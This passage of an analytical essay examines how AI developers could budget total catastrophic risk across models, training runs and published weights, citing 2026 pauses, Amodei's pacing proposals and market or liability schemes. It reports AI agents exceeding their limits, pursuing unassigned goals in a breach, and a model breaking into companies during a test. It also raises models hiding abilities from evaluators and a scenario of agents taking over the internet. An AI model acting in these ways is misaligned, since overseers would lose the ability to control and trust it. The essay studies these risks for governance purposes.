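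Smaller-scale research continued. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* adds that Anthropic postponed some launches while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and delayed full internal use of one advanced model to test it further. The company may extend the training delay if its safety work has not produced good enough results by January.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are ready. The post reports that Anthropic had already told investors, in a filing on 26 October, about a delay of more than a month. It accepts that something in the schedule did change, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic still released two new models on 9 November.

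The move from November to January also illustrates a weakness of budgets that reset each calendar year. Moving a training run with a risk of 0.3 percentage points past New Year would free 0.3 points of the 2026 budget, even if the run became no safer. A budget that covered any twelve consecutive months would still count the run alongside the previous autumn's work. Anthropic has no such budget, so it cannot have moved the run to free up room in one.

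### Shared weaknesses instead of totals

The table shows what prompted each of the main cutbacks and whether it affected more than one model.

| Cutback | What prompted it | Several models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security effort, April | Exposure growing faster than defences | Yes |
| Anthropic's freeze on RL environments, April | Faulty environments and too few checks | Yes |
| OpenAI's pauses, July and August | The breach, and test evidence about Astra | Yes |
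| Anthropic's pauses, August | Cyber incidents during evaluations | Yes |
| OpenAI's pause, September | Agents that exceeded their limits | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Results of internal tests | No |
| Anthropic's delayed pretraining, November | Precaution | Mainly one |

Most of the broader cutbacks followed the discovery of a weakness that many models shared, such as a research environment that might let any of them reach the internet. In the earlier example of twenty models behind one safeguard, the safeguard had a 1 in 500 chance of failing, so the total risk was about 0.2%. If the company learned that the true chance was 1 in 50, the total would rise to about 2%, even though the models had not changed. The company could sensibly pause everything that relied on the safeguard without calculating the total first. OpenAI and Anthropic both did something like this in the summer.

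Waiting for an incident or failed test before cutting back works badly when risk grows gradually through many individually acceptable releases, because there may never be one.

Companies also respond to incidents differently. KTVU reports that Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini AI had broken into three companies during a test in May. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on the partisan website Freedom Bunker. Google may have strengthened its safeguards first, but it still expanded its range of models that autumn.

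### Proposals to slow the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models slowly enough for safety work to keep up. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The other was the Hugging Face breach, which had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

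Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Current models are much more informative, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
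2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The second step is a response to the fact that one company's restraint does little to reduce the industry's total risk. But that step would limit only how fast the industry moves, and a slower industry could still accumulate unacceptable risk if its safeguards did not improve.

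OpenAI's proposal that month, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, covers a different tool, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a particular setting. A developer that wrote one before each training run would have to set out its reasons for starting. OpenAI gave only an outline of its reasons when it restarted its largest run in August. Someone would still need to add up the remaining risk from all the runs.

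In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for US legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Companies would have to assess risk before training a new frontier model, before using it internally, and before releasing it. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the fifth principle would let authorities block the training or use of a model that did not meet the safety standards for its level of capability.

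These powers would cover training runs and internal models, but they would still apply to one model at a time, and none of the five principles limits a company's total risk.

Amodei's proposed speed limit is a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, with an exception for safety and security research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

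OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Such limits would restrict how capable any one system could be, but not how many systems a company could run just below that level.

### Objections from both sides

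Rival companies largely welcomed the September essay. Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the call, but thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would limit the risk from released models, but the risk from internal models would keep growing.

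Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had already tried to address the American worry by arguing that a slowdown must not let China overtake, and by backing restrictions on chip exports, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. His position may satisfy some people in Washington, but it makes an agreement with China harder.

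Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected to the legal speed limit proposed in the November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but said nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects established companies, which can afford large legal teams, to write the rules in their own favour. A legal limit on total risk would raise the same concerns, particularly if regulators divided the industry's allowance among existing developers and left none for new ones.

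Other critics thought the proposals far too weak. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at the 14-day wait. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days, whereas waiting 60 to 90 days would add about a year to a year and a half. Either delay could be shorter in practice, because a company could continue its research with older models while it waited.

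Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of how the company would discover this or why it would then stop. A published risk limit would make the promise more definite, since people could ask whether Anthropic had reached it, though they would need someone with enough access to check the answer. thezvi reports that the companies have not given their embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

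## How a budget for one developer could work

To run an aggregate risk budget, a developer would choose a harm, a period and a limit, list everything that adds to the risk, estimate how much each item adds, and compare the total with the limit. It would also need to decide what level of risk would trigger reductions and how it would make them. The example below works through these steps for an imaginary developer, using invented numbers.

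*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a company's risk tolerance as a "budget" that it may "spend" on developing models. The company can divide the budget among capabilities, so one that wanted to improve its models' programming might reserve a larger share for the risk of cyberattacks. But in its risk register, the company would record only the risk level of its riskiest model for each danger, so a company with ten equally dangerous models would make the same entry as a company with one. The imaginary developer therefore gives every activity its own entry.

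Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define a risk budget mathematically, but only for a single AI system in use. They divide the system's expected harm among its data, hardware and model, then update the estimates by comparing its actual behaviour with their predictions. They acknowledge that the division is approximate, because the parts interact and behaviour alone may not show which one caused a problem. A company-wide budget has the same difficulty when several models share a safeguard.

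### A limit and a list of activities

The imaginary developer counts any event that kills more than 1,000 people if its models materially contributed to it. It counts the event even if a competitor's model could have given the same help, so it can't lower its total by pointing to careless rivals. The budget covers any twelve consecutive months, so the developer can't stay within it by delaying a training run until the next calendar year.

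The limit is a 1% chance, or 10,000 in a million. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is lenient. It is a hundred times the guideline US regulators use for a reactor's core damage frequency, and core damage can happen without killing anyone.

For each activity, the table shows the chances in a million that it would lead to such an event if it continued at its present scale for a year.

| Activity | Lower estimate | Middle estimate | Upper estimate |
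|---|---|---|---|
| Newest public model | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Internal model | 18 | 180 | 1,800 |
| Training runs | 14 | 140 | 1,400 |
| Four older public models | 12 | 120 | 1,200 |
| Possible theft of weights | 6 | 60 | 600 |
| Weights published earlier | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| People using several models together | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| **Total** | **80** | **800** | **8,000** |

Every range here runs from a tenth of the middle estimate to ten times it. Real ranges would vary in width from risk to risk, because a company can run trials to measure how much a model helps a novice but has no record of past model escapes to learn from.

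### Adding up the estimates

The middle estimates add up to 8% of the limit, and the upper estimates add up to 80%. The developer compares the upper total with the limit and passes.

The upper total would be far too pessimistic if the errors in the seven estimates were unrelated, because it assumes that all seven are ten times too low at once. But the same analysts probably made all the estimates from similar tests. If they wrongly assumed that models don't hide their abilities during testing, they would have underestimated the risk from several activities at once. The upper total is therefore a reasonable figure to use until the developer knows more about the errors in its estimates.

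The catastrophes themselves may also share causes. With the upper estimates, the true total is between the largest entry (2,000) and the sum (8,000), and the developer again uses the sum.

It should also note which safeguards each activity relies on. Suppose the same filter protects all the public models, and the developer discovers that the filter has been off for some users, as Anthropic did in 2026. If that makes the public models five times as dangerous, their combined upper estimate rises from 3,200 to 16,000 and the developer's total rises to 20,800, more than twice the limit. The developer can do this calculation for every shared safeguard before anything fails, to find out which ones it most needs to check or back up.

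*Underwriting the Agent Economy* distinguishes three kinds of dependence: systems can share safeguards, an outside event such as the discovery of a new jailbreak can affect many separate systems, and AI agents can set off failures in one another. A list of safeguards would reveal only the first kind, so the developer would have to look for the other two separately.

### When reductions have to begin

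A developer that waits to reduce its risk until it reaches the limit will exceed that limit, because the risk keeps growing while the reductions take effect. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* advises developers to be prepared by the time the risk is unacceptably high, and a short formula shows how early they have to act.

If the risk doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) over the L months that reductions take to work. To be no higher than the limit at the end of that time, it must start no higher than:

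trigger level = limit × 2^(−L/T)

Suppose the risk doubles every four months and reductions take six months. The risk will grow by a factor of about 2.8 in that time, so reductions must begin when it reaches about 35% of the limit. If the true risk could also be ten times the middle estimate, reductions must begin when the middle estimate reaches about 3.5% of the limit.

| Time reductions take | Trigger level if risk doubles every 4 months | Trigger level if risk doubles every 12 months |
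|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 84% of the limit | 94% |
| 3 months | 59% | 84% |
| 6 months | 35% | 71% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 50% |

A tenfold margin for error would divide every figure in the table by ten.

The imaginary developer should have started cutting back when its upper estimate reached about 3,540, which is 35% of the limit. That was almost five months ago, and the upper estimate is now 8,000. If the developer starts now, its upper estimate will pass the limit in less than six weeks and reach about 22,600 before the reductions take effect. Its middle estimate will then be about 2,260, less than a quarter of the limit, so managers who looked only at the middle estimate would see no emergency at any point.

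A developer that calculates its total for the first time may therefore have to start reducing risk immediately, even though its best estimate is a small fraction of the limit. Waiting a few months to improve the estimate helps only if research reduces the uncertainty faster than the risk grows. For example, if a four-month study narrows the margin of error from tenfold to fivefold while the best estimate doubles from 800 to 1,600, the upper estimate is still 8,000.

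The formula treats the limit as a ceiling on the current yearly rate of risk, which is stricter than a twelve-month budget. If the imaginary developer's risk had been doubling every four months all along, its accumulated upper estimate for the twelve months ending when the reductions took effect would be about 9,500, just inside the budget. To stay within the budget after that, it would have to cut its yearly rate from 22,600 to roughly 5,000. A developer that relied on the budget alone could make its cuts later, but would have to make much deeper ones.

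The developer can also slow the growth in risk by not approving new releases or training runs while it prepares larger reductions. This helps a good deal, but risk would still grow somewhat as customers connected existing models to more tools and attackers found new ways around the safeguards.

### Choosing what to cut

The next table ranks ways to reduce risk by how quickly they could work. The times are rough judgements, and the risk reductions apply only to the imaginary developer.

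| Reduction | Time to take effect | How easily the developer can reverse it | Cut in upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the newest model to vetted customers | Hours to days | Easily | 1,000 |
| Pause training | Hours to days | Easily, but the delay is expensive | 1,400 |
| Halve internal use | Days to weeks | Easily, but research slows, including safety research | 900 |
| Withdraw the older models | Weeks, or less in an emergency | With difficulty once customers have moved | 1,200 |
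| Strengthen safeguards | Weeks to months | Easily, though it would seldom need to | Depends on the safeguard |

The 2026 cutbacks roughly fit this order. OpenAI stopped risky work in its research clusters immediately after the Hugging Face breach, while Anthropic's company-wide security effort lasted from April until early summer for most teams.

The order changes if the developer cares most about reductions that last. Ziosi and colleagues describe a hierarchy from established safety standards that puts inherently safe design first, then protective devices, then instructions for users. Protection built into a product's design is more likely to keep working. A pause ends when the developer restarts training, so quick reductions mainly give it time to build better safeguards.

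However, Campos and colleagues say that developers have few ways to limit the most serious risks, so in practice they control risk mostly through how capable they make their models. The paper recommends doing most of the risk management before the final training run, when a company can forecast the model's abilities and has time to install protections. Preparing early would also raise the trigger level. If it cut the time needed to reduce risk from six months to one, the imaginary developer could wait until its risk reached 84% of the limit before acting, instead of 35%.

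The first four reductions in the table together lower the upper estimate by 4,500, to 3,500. That is just under the trigger level, so if growth resumed at the old pace, the developer would have to start reducing risk again within days. The 3,500 figure assumes that customers of the older models stop using AI from this developer. If they switch to its newest model, some of the risk will be counted in another row.

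### Weights that outsiders hold

These reductions don't affect the weights the developer has already published. The upper estimate for those weights is 500, a twentieth of the limit, but it can grow as people retrain the model and build better tools for it. If it doubled every four months, it alone would reach the limit in about 17 months. The developer could then be over its limit even if it switched off all its own computers.

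Theft would be worse, because a stolen model would probably be newer. Suppose thieves copied the newest model and the copy had an upper estimate of 5,000. That estimate would replace the 600 for possible theft and bring the total to 12,400. Even after all four reductions, the total would be 7,900, more than twice the trigger level.

Once other people have a model's weights, reducing the risk takes effectively infinite time, so the trigger formula gives a level of zero. The developer has to make its decision before publishing the weights, and should count the risk they could pose in later years as well as the first. That risk might eventually fall if society builds better defences. The developer can help pay for these but can't rely on them arriving in time.

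### Bending the estimates

A company with a risk limit has a reason to keep its risk estimates low, and changing one uncertain input may be enough to avoid an expensive pause.

The developer could reduce this problem by choosing its method before it sees the results, and by applying any later change of method to earlier months too. If a new method halved this month's estimate, it would also lower last month's, so the change would not look like a real reduction in risk. Campos and colleagues also propose separating the executives who take risks from a chief risk officer who challenges them, and having auditors report to the board.

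Estimators could also predict smaller events that happen often enough to check, such as how many successful jailbreaks the company will find next quarter. If they predict 5 and the company finds 40, they should widen their ranges. A bad record on small events would be a strong reason to distrust their estimates of catastrophes, though a good record would not prove that they could estimate catastrophes well. These precautions make manipulation easier to detect, but preventing it would take outsiders with enough access to repeat the estimates and the power to reject them.

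### Spending up to the limit

A budget might also encourage risks that a company would otherwise avoid. Suppose a developer with an upper total of 2,000 plans a product that would add 300, and a cheap safeguard would reduce this to 100. Both versions fit the budget, so a manager who cared only about the limit could leave the safeguard out.

The developer could follow the safety engineers' rule of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, even when it is already below the limit. This would make cheap safeguards compulsory. The developer could also refuse activities with little benefit and make sure that no team's bonus depends on using its full share of the budget. Unused allowance should expire, which happens automatically if the budget always covers the most recent twelve months.

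These rules depend on judgement, and a company under commercial pressure may decide that very little is practicable. The trigger level gives some further protection. The imaginary developer has to start cutting risk at about a third of its limit, so it cannot plan activities that would use the rest.

### Counting defensive benefits

The worked budget counts the harm that models add but leaves out the harm they prevent. A model that finds weaknesses in software might lower total risk by helping defenders fix them before criminals exploit them. If the newest model adds 200 of harm, by the middle estimate, and prevents 600 elsewhere, withdrawing it would make people less safe.

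The developer could allow a credit for such benefits, but a generous credit would be easy to abuse. A cautious rule would use the lower estimate of the benefit and the upper estimate of the harm. With tenfold ranges, the model in the example would receive a credit of 60 against a risk of 2,000. The rule could also limit credits to the same kind of danger, so that better cyber defence could not offset a greater risk of biological attack. US nuclear regulators similarly restrict which risks plant owners may offset.

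This rule would sometimes keep a useful model off the market. The developer could often avoid that by releasing the model only to defenders, which would preserve much of the benefit and lower the upper estimate. In the remaining cases, an outside body could approve a larger credit after examining the evidence. The developer shouldn't be able to grant itself one, because nearly every company believes its products do more good than harm.

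### Moving risk to other developers

If one developer cuts back, its customers may go to a competitor with weaker safeguards. The effect depends on the share of use that moves, s, and on how risky the competitor's models are compared with the developer's own, k:

net reduction = cut × (1 − s × k)

The imaginary developer cuts its risk by 2,200 by restricting or withdrawing public models. If 60% of that use moves to a competitor whose models are twice as dangerous, the competitor's risk rises by 2,640, a net increase of 440. But the developer also cuts 2,300 from training and internal use, which doesn't drive any customers away, so total risk still falls by 1,860. A developer worried about helping careless rivals should therefore start by reducing the risk from training and internal use.

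Those cuts could still help rivals indirectly, by making the developer lose its lead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simulated race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and that they also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. Volunteers in an experiment are a weak guide to how AI companies behave, but the result suggests that a developer that falls behind after cutting back may find it harder to stay within its budget.

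### Dividing a limit among developers

A limit for the whole industry would address the problem more directly, if somebody could decide how to divide it among developers. Suppose five developers, including the imaginary one, A, must together stay below the same 1%, and their upper estimates now total 2%.

| Developer | Upper estimate now | Equal shares | Shares in proportion to present risk |
|---|---|---|---|
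| A | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| B | 6,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| C | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| D | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| E | 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 |

Equal shares are simple and favour companies that have been careful or small. Company A would have to cut its risk by three-quarters, and might try to split into two companies to claim a second share. Proportional shares would be easier for A to accept, but they reward it for having taken the most risk and force E, the safest developer, to halve its risk. Neither method leaves anything for a new company unless the regulator keeps part of the limit in reserve.

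Tradable permits would let E sell the half of its equal share that it doesn't need. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) proposes a version based on computing power, which is easier to measure than risk. A regulator would cap the total computing power for high-stakes training runs, and each developer would need permits for the amount it uses. Independent evaluators would set a multiplier for each developer, so one with poor safeguards might need 150 permits for a run for which a safer rival would need 80. Christoph acknowledges that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold, and that the EU's carbon market at first issued too many permits, which made prices crash.

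Other proposals cap different things. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would limit the computing power that companies use to run models for consumers, mainly to encourage efficiency. It leaves out the rest of AI development because a total cap could harm research. "Plan A", a scenario by Larsen and co-authors quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), would cap the production of computing hardware and robots and auction the permits. A cap on hardware comes closest to covering training, internal use and public use together, but it would not account for safeguards, which can greatly change how dangerous the same hardware is.

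A government could set the same maximum for every AI system instead of dividing a budget among developers. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a worldwide ban on systems trained with more than 10^24 computing operations. California's law now begins to apply at 100 times that level, so the ban would cover every model the law treats as frontier AI. The ban would be easier to enforce than a market, but it would not limit the number of systems below the maximum.

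Companies might also agree to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose research creates a shared danger of disaster, and finds that an agreement is harder to sustain the longer new capabilities stay hidden inside a company. A company that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rivals respond. Independent evaluators inside each company could shorten the time that capabilities stay hidden. The model assumes that a capability creates risk only after this hidden period, but the incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing, so secrecy may be more dangerous than the model implies.

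Agreement would be easier if the companies believed the danger was very large. A comment under *marginal risk is bs* points out that a developer facing an 80% chance of extinction has a selfish reason to stop. Each company would then prefer to hold back as long as the others did, and the main task would be to assure each one that the others were holding back. When the risk is smaller, a company may profit by continuing regardless of what the others do, so an agreement would need penalties.

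### Making developers pay for the shared risk

Insurance and liability law could make developers pay for risk without giving each one a fixed share. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) and Lawfare both published a proposal to make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not pay for. According to the proposal, companies would then have a financial reason to monitor each other. If each of five developers could pay $50 billion and one caused $500 billion in damage, the others would owe $200 billion between them. Half the damage would still go unpaid, so the companies would have too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

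*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026), an article in AI Frontiers, suggests catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put up money that they lose if a defined disaster happens, and the developer pays them a high rate of interest for taking that risk. An independent index of each developer's safety would set part of the rate, so careless companies would pay more. If investors refused to buy the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the risk was higher than the developers claimed. This would be a useful check on estimates that a company had distorted to fit its budget.

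The cover would be small at first, though. Reti and Weil think five developers paying about $10 million a year each could initially support $350 million to $500 million of cover, while California's law counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion. They say the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators required such cover, more companies took part and investors gained confidence. They also warn that bonds that pay out on the whole industry's losses could weaken each company's reason to be careful, because all of them would share the cost of one company's failure.

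Insurers have begun to limit their exposure to AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes a product from the reinsurer Munich Re that caps the cover for each customer and requires regular reports, which help the reinsurer notice a cluster of failures early. The paper predicts that private contracts like this will appear before any public scheme. Such contracts cap what the insurer could lose, but the developer can still add uninsured risk.
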